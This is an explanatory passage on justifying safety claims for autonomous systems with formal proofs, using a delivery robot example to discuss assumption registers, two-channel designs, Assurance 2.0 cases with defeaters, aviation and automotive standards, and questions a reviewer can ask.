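The register for the delivery robot lists ten assumptions. The chance p that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so keeping that sum to 1% allows an average of 0.1% per assumption. The original proof assumed that people stand still, which is false on any working day. For that proof, p is close to 100%, and better evidence for the other nine assumptions would not help.

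This makes a 1% chance of imperfection hard to justify. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified storage systems and found that two had bugs in their interface code that could crash a server or destroy data. The systems were research prototypes, but an assessor who had given each a 1% chance of being imperfect would have been badly wrong. The reply to the objection is therefore more useful for comparing designs or finding the weakest assumption than for defending a very small p.

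### A small verified part beside a large unverified one

A lower p is easier to justify for something simple. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a program of about 100,000 lines has a much simpler hard-wired backup.

Suppose the delivery robot's navigation software alone would hit one person in 1,000, and the engineers add a small, formally verified emergency brake with a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two figures gives a collision probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per encounter. This is valid because the brake's imperfection, if it has one, is a fixed property of its design, and an imperfect brake is already assumed to fail whenever the navigation does. Simply multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels would not be valid,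 because an encounter that is hard for one is probably hard for the other.

To this the assessor adds C, the probability of something that defeats both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirement:

P(collision) ≤ C + 1/1,000 × 1/100.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which gives a total of two in 100,000, twice the manager's limit. If the navigation and the brake use the same camera, C also includes every case in which the camera misses someone, and it will probably be much larger than the rest of the total.

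### Connecting the proof to a safety claim

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim, together with the evidence and assumptions behind it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes stricter assurance cases, which must also record *defeaters* (reasons to doubt the argument) and the answers to them. A defeater may suggest that a claim is false, or that the evidence doesn't support it.

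This illustrative case is for the delivery robot, now limited to 0.45 m/s. The top claim is that the robot has at most a 0.25% chance of hitting anyone in its next 1,000 encounters in this corridor during office hours.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model satisfies P at 0.45 m/s | A finished model check | The tool may be unsound | A separate program checked the certificate, and a hand calculation agrees |
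| The brakes manage 0.8 m/s² | 200 stops on a wet floor with a full load | Tyres wear | A brake test every morning |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | A month of recordings | People may behave differently around the robot | New recordings once staff are used to it |
| The sensor never misses a person twice in a row | Recorded encounters | A dark coat stays dark | None yet |
| An imperfect robot would probably have shown it | 1,000 trials without a collision | Volunteers may take more care than visitors | Trials with people who had not met the robot |

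The hand calculation combines the bad conditions that the register treated separately. If the robot has weak brakes and misses one reading, and the person keeps walking towards it, the two together cover 2.92 m of the 3 m between them before the robot stops.

The fourth row has no answer, so the assessor can't justify a 1% doubt, and the top claim doesn't follow, however good the proof is. The manager could reject the robot, restrict it to hours when the corridor is closed to people, or ask for a second sensor that works on a different principle. A single confidence figure would not have shown which of these was needed. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

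### What regulators and standards accept

Formal proof has its clearest role in aviation. In the US, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA lists as active, recognises DO-178C together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. DO-333 lets developers replace some of the required testing with formal verification. They can't use it on its own, and their plan must state which objectives apply to which software and how they will meet them. Developers can therefore use a proof to get credit for particular steps in developing the software, but not for the safety of the aircraft.

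Europe's counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also describes one acceptable means of compliance, and developers may propose another if it ensures equivalent safety. Airbus had earned credit for formal methods on the A380 before DO-333 existed, though *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that persuading the authorities was not trivial. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* page gives worked examples of theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation on a flight guidance system, and says developers will probably need more guidance than DO-333 gives.

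EASA has proposed separate specifications for AI in aircraft (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, so it doesn't yet offer a way to approve an aircraft that decides alone.

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for car electronics. It isn't law, but carmakers require it in contracts, according to *ISO 26262*, a guide by the software supplier itemis. For functions in its two most critical classes, the standard highly recommends semi-formal methods, structured notations without a full mathematical proof. It also highly recommends requirements-based tests in every class, as the testing company Rapita Systems shows, so a proof supplements those tests. ISO states that the software part doesn't address nominal performance, so whether a fully working sensor recognises a pedestrian is a matter for other standards.

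IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, gained a specification on mathematical and logical techniques for software in 2024. According to a summary of the specification by DIN (2026), the German standards body, successful use of these techniques increases confidence that the software meets its required safety level. The software still has to meet the rest of the standard.

Standards give less guidance for robots than for aircraft. Fisher and colleagues list several standards but don't describe any as having a counterpart to DO-333. Of those listed, ISO 13482 for personal care robots probably comes closest to the delivery robot. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards said little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty, and that nobody could yet turn the written standards into formal specifications for a tool to check.

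### Which method for which part

Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, and propose a framework that divides an autonomous system into three layers:

- *Reactions* are the low-level control that responds directly to the surroundings. For the delivery robot, this is braking.
- *Rules* prescribe specific behaviour, such as stopping when the sensor reports a person.
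- *Principles* guide choices that no rule covers, such as whether to block a doorway or roll back towards someone during a fire alarm.

Dividing the system this way lets a regulator ask for different evidence about each layer, such as measurements and proofs about motion for braking, and model checking for the rules. Principles are the hardest to certify because people must agree on the priorities before anyone can verify them. The reasons for a decision also matter. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

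Farrell and colleagues report another way to choose verification methods. A group at their workshop scored autonomous systems from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including how open the environment is, how complex perception is, and how quickly a human would have to take over. If someone scored verification methods on the same characteristics, an engineer could compare the profiles to see which methods fit a system. The group didn't score the methods, and it acknowledges that its scores for the systems are subjective. All the systems scored 4 or 5 for risk, so that characteristic barely distinguishes them. The group's suggestion that bounded model checking is a natural choice for complex perception also looks doubtful, because no model checker can help until someone has written down what the perception software should do.

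Engineers can combine methods by applying several to the same part, or by giving each part its own method and linking the parts through assumptions and guarantees. For the delivery robot, the perception team would guarantee no more than one missed reading in a row, and the braking proof would assume it. Both teams must mean the same thing by that condition. The handover robot's verdict changed from pass to fail after a correction to its model, which had used an error rate per handover as if it were a rate per reading. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether different methods applied to one system really check the same property, and whether anyone can calculate an overall confidence from their results. Until someone can, the assurance case has to explain in words how each result supports the next.

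### Questions for a reviewer

These questions apply to any claim that an autonomous system is "formally verified". An answer from the right-hand column means the claim should carry no weight in the safety argument, although other evidence may still show that the system is safe. If an answer is only incomplete, it may be enough to lower the system's speed, reduce its operating area or shorten its approval period.

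| Question | Answer that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| What exactly did you prove? | "That it is safe", with no formula to read |
| Which parts and versions does the proof cover? | "The whole system", or a version that is no longer in use |
| What does the proof assume, and how did you test each assumption? | There is no list, or the list leaves out perception |
| How do you know that the model includes everything the machine does? | Nobody has compared it with recordings of the real machine |
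| What can people and other machines do in the environment model? | Only what the designers expect of them |
| Which deliberate faults make the property fail? | Nobody has tried any, or a dangerous one still passes |
| Did the verifier finish, and what checked its answer? | "It reported no errors" |
| Do simulations and physical trials agree with the proof, including on the causes of failure? | They agree only because the engineers fitted the model to the trials |
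| What happens if an assumption fails during operation? | A monitor writes it to a log, or the fallback needs the same assumption |
| How likely is it that something in this argument is wrong? | "It can't be, because we have a proof" |
| What change or event would make you withdraw the claim? | "None" |
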